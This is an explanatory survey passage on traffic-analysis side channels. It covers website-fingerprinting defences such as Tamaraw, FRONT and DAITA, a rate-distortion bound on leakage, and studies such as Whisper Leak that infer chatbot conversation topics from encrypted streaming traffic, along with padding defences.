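Lantern's *website fingerprint* page summarises a 2026 defence called Chameleon, which reportedly added 131% extra data, compared with 198% for Adaptive Tamaraw, and kept four attacks below 27% accuracy. The accuracy result covers only those four attacks, and the same page describes a newer type of attack that regains accuracy against defences that had resisted retrained classifiers.

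### Why an average limit is weaker than a worst-case one

Tamaraw and its adaptive version limit the attacker's accuracy only on average over page loads. Suppose users visit 100 sites equally often. Ninety of them fall into nine groups of ten, and the sites within each group look identical to the attacker. Each of the other ten has a unique length. The attacker is right 10% of the time for the first ninety sites and always right for the last ten, so the average is 19%. A user who visits one of those last ten sites has no protection, even though the defence meets a limit of 20%.

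Khajavi and Wang acknowledge that a limit for every observed pattern would be stricter than an average, but say that defences rarely achieve such a limit in practice. Earlier researchers also reported averages, so using an average makes the results easier to compare.

The limit also depends on how many sites the attacker has to choose between. An investigator may already know that someone visited either a hospital's cancer page or its car park page. If the two pages end at different lengths, the investigator can tell which one it was from a single visit, however low the average over 95 sites was. Differential privacy with a small ε would still protect the user, provided the two streams count as neighbours.

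### The smallest possible leak

An attack experiment can show that a defence leaks, but not whether another defence could have leaked less for the same overhead. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense*, calculate a minimum:

R(D) = the smallest I(X; Y) that any defence can achieve with an average distortion of at most D

Here X is the site, Y is what an observer sees of one packet, such as the delay before it, and I(X; Y) is the mutual information between them, which Liu and colleagues measure in bits. PAC privacy also limits this mutual information.

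Distortion is the average distance by which the defence moves the packets' features from their original values, when it rearranges them with as little movement as possible. Suppose packets from one site are always 10 milliseconds apart and packets from another are always 30 milliseconds apart. If the defence makes both gaps 20 milliseconds, each moves by 10 and the delays no longer reveal anything. That is half the distance between the two sites, which in this model is always the minimum distortion needed to hide the difference between two equally likely sites. The first part of the distortion removes the most leakage, so some defence can remove at least half of the leakage with half of the distortion needed to remove all of it.

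D differs from bandwidth and waiting time. A real system usually has to send a dummy packet to shorten a gap from 30 milliseconds to 20, and D doesn't count the bytes in that packet. Liu and colleagues point out that buffers and the internet's acknowledgement rules prevent real systems from reaching zero leakage.

They then measured how far three defences were from the minimum.

| Defence | Leakage above the minimum (bits per packet) | Distortion used, as a share of what would remove all leakage |
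|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 0.028 | 89.2% |
| WTF-PAD | 0.034 | 83.6% |
| TrafficSliver | 0.124 | 46.4% |

In all three cases, a better-designed defence could have leaked less with the same amount of distortion. Liu and colleagues think this is because FRONT and WTF-PAD add packets in the same way for every site, instead of moving each site's delays towards those of the others.

The figures don't rank the defences by how well they protect people. FRONT comes closest to the minimum, yet attackers have identified almost 96% of the sites behind it. TrafficSliver did best in the 2023 tests but is furthest from the minimum, because the calculation covers only delays and leaves out the benefit of hiding most of the packets. A gap of 0.028 bits is also larger than it sounds, because telling two sites apart takes only one bit and a page load can contain thousands of packets. The measurements cover only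 five pairs of sites, which Liu and colleagues chose because their delays differed most.

The model's biggest simplification is to treat packets as independent. It even draws a new site for each packet, whereas a real page load comes from one site. Real attacks rely heavily on packet order. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the cells in each page load and retrained their network, its accuracy against FRONT fell from 54.2% to 7.6%. The minimum is exact for defences that handle every packet separately, and Liu and colleagues argue that it is still a lower limit for some defences with shared randomness. For defences that react to earlier packets, the true minimum is unknown.

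R(D) is also an average, so it has the same weakness as Tamaraw's limit.

### Chatbot replies

Chatbots send their replies a few words at a time so that users don't have to wait for the whole answer. Encryption adds only a fixed amount to each piece, so the length of an encrypted piece reveals the length of its text.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a conversation with a language model. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different ways, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the traffic. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both the share of target conversations found and the share of alerts that are correct. A perfect attack scores 100% and guessing scores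 about 50%. For 17 of the models, the best attack scored more than 98%.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that, for 17 models, an attacker could find at least a fifth of the conversations on the topic without any false alarms if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned it. This projection goes well beyond the data, because even if none of the 11,716 other questions had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, an attacker who found a fifth of the target conversations would get about 13 false alarms for every correct detection.

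They tried three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that proved unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random padding changes the size of each piece but not the number of pieces or their timing, and over a long reply the random amounts partly average out. Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models that McDonald and Bar Or tested. Fake packets kept replies fast but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think that random padding probably makes current attacks impractical, but that a better attack could change this. Nobody scaled the padding to the largest difference it had to hide, as differential privacy would require, so there is no guaranteed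 limit on what a better attack could reveal.

Cloudflare added random padding in 2024, after researchers reconstructed replies from the lengths of individual tokens. McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or never replied.

These fixes don't reach every product built on the models. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of setting up a chatbot service and found that only one had full defences. Only large companies padded their traffic, and developers who build on other companies' models often can't add padding themselves. In tests with medical and legal conversations, the attack identified the topic about 90% of the time and recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation.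 The attacker could collect examples from the same service the victim used, which is realistic for a public chatbot but not for every private one.

Results are hard to compare across studies because the studies used different models, questions and network conditions. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) introduces a common set of tests that varies the wording of questions, the randomness of replies and the amount of traffic the observer sees.

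### What people can use today

Few of these defences are used outside the laboratory. One obstacle is the extra data they send. Mathews and colleagues doubt that Tor's developers and users would accept 48% to 98% more traffic when attackers still succeed most of the time. Simulations may also understate the effect of this extra traffic, since padding for many users at once would slow down Tor's volunteer-run servers. Delaying packets is harder to deploy than adding them, because both the user's software and a Tor server have to queue data and release it at precise times.

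Newer internet protocols make padding easier. QUIC, which carries a growing share of web traffic, has a frame type for padding, but the standard doesn't specify when to use it.

DAITA (Defense against AI-guided Traffic Analysis) is a defence that customers of the Swedish company Mullvad VPN can already switch on. Mullvad built it by adding Maybenot, a framework for running traffic defences, to the WireGuard protocol that carries its customers' data, as *Maybenot* (2023) describes. The framework can run many different defences and includes a simulator for testing them on recorded traffic. The framework doesn't provide a guarantee of its own, so a customer's protection depends on which defence Mullvad runs, and the evidence for that defence comes from tests against current attacks. WTF-PAD and FRONT also did well in such tests before stronger classifiers arrived.
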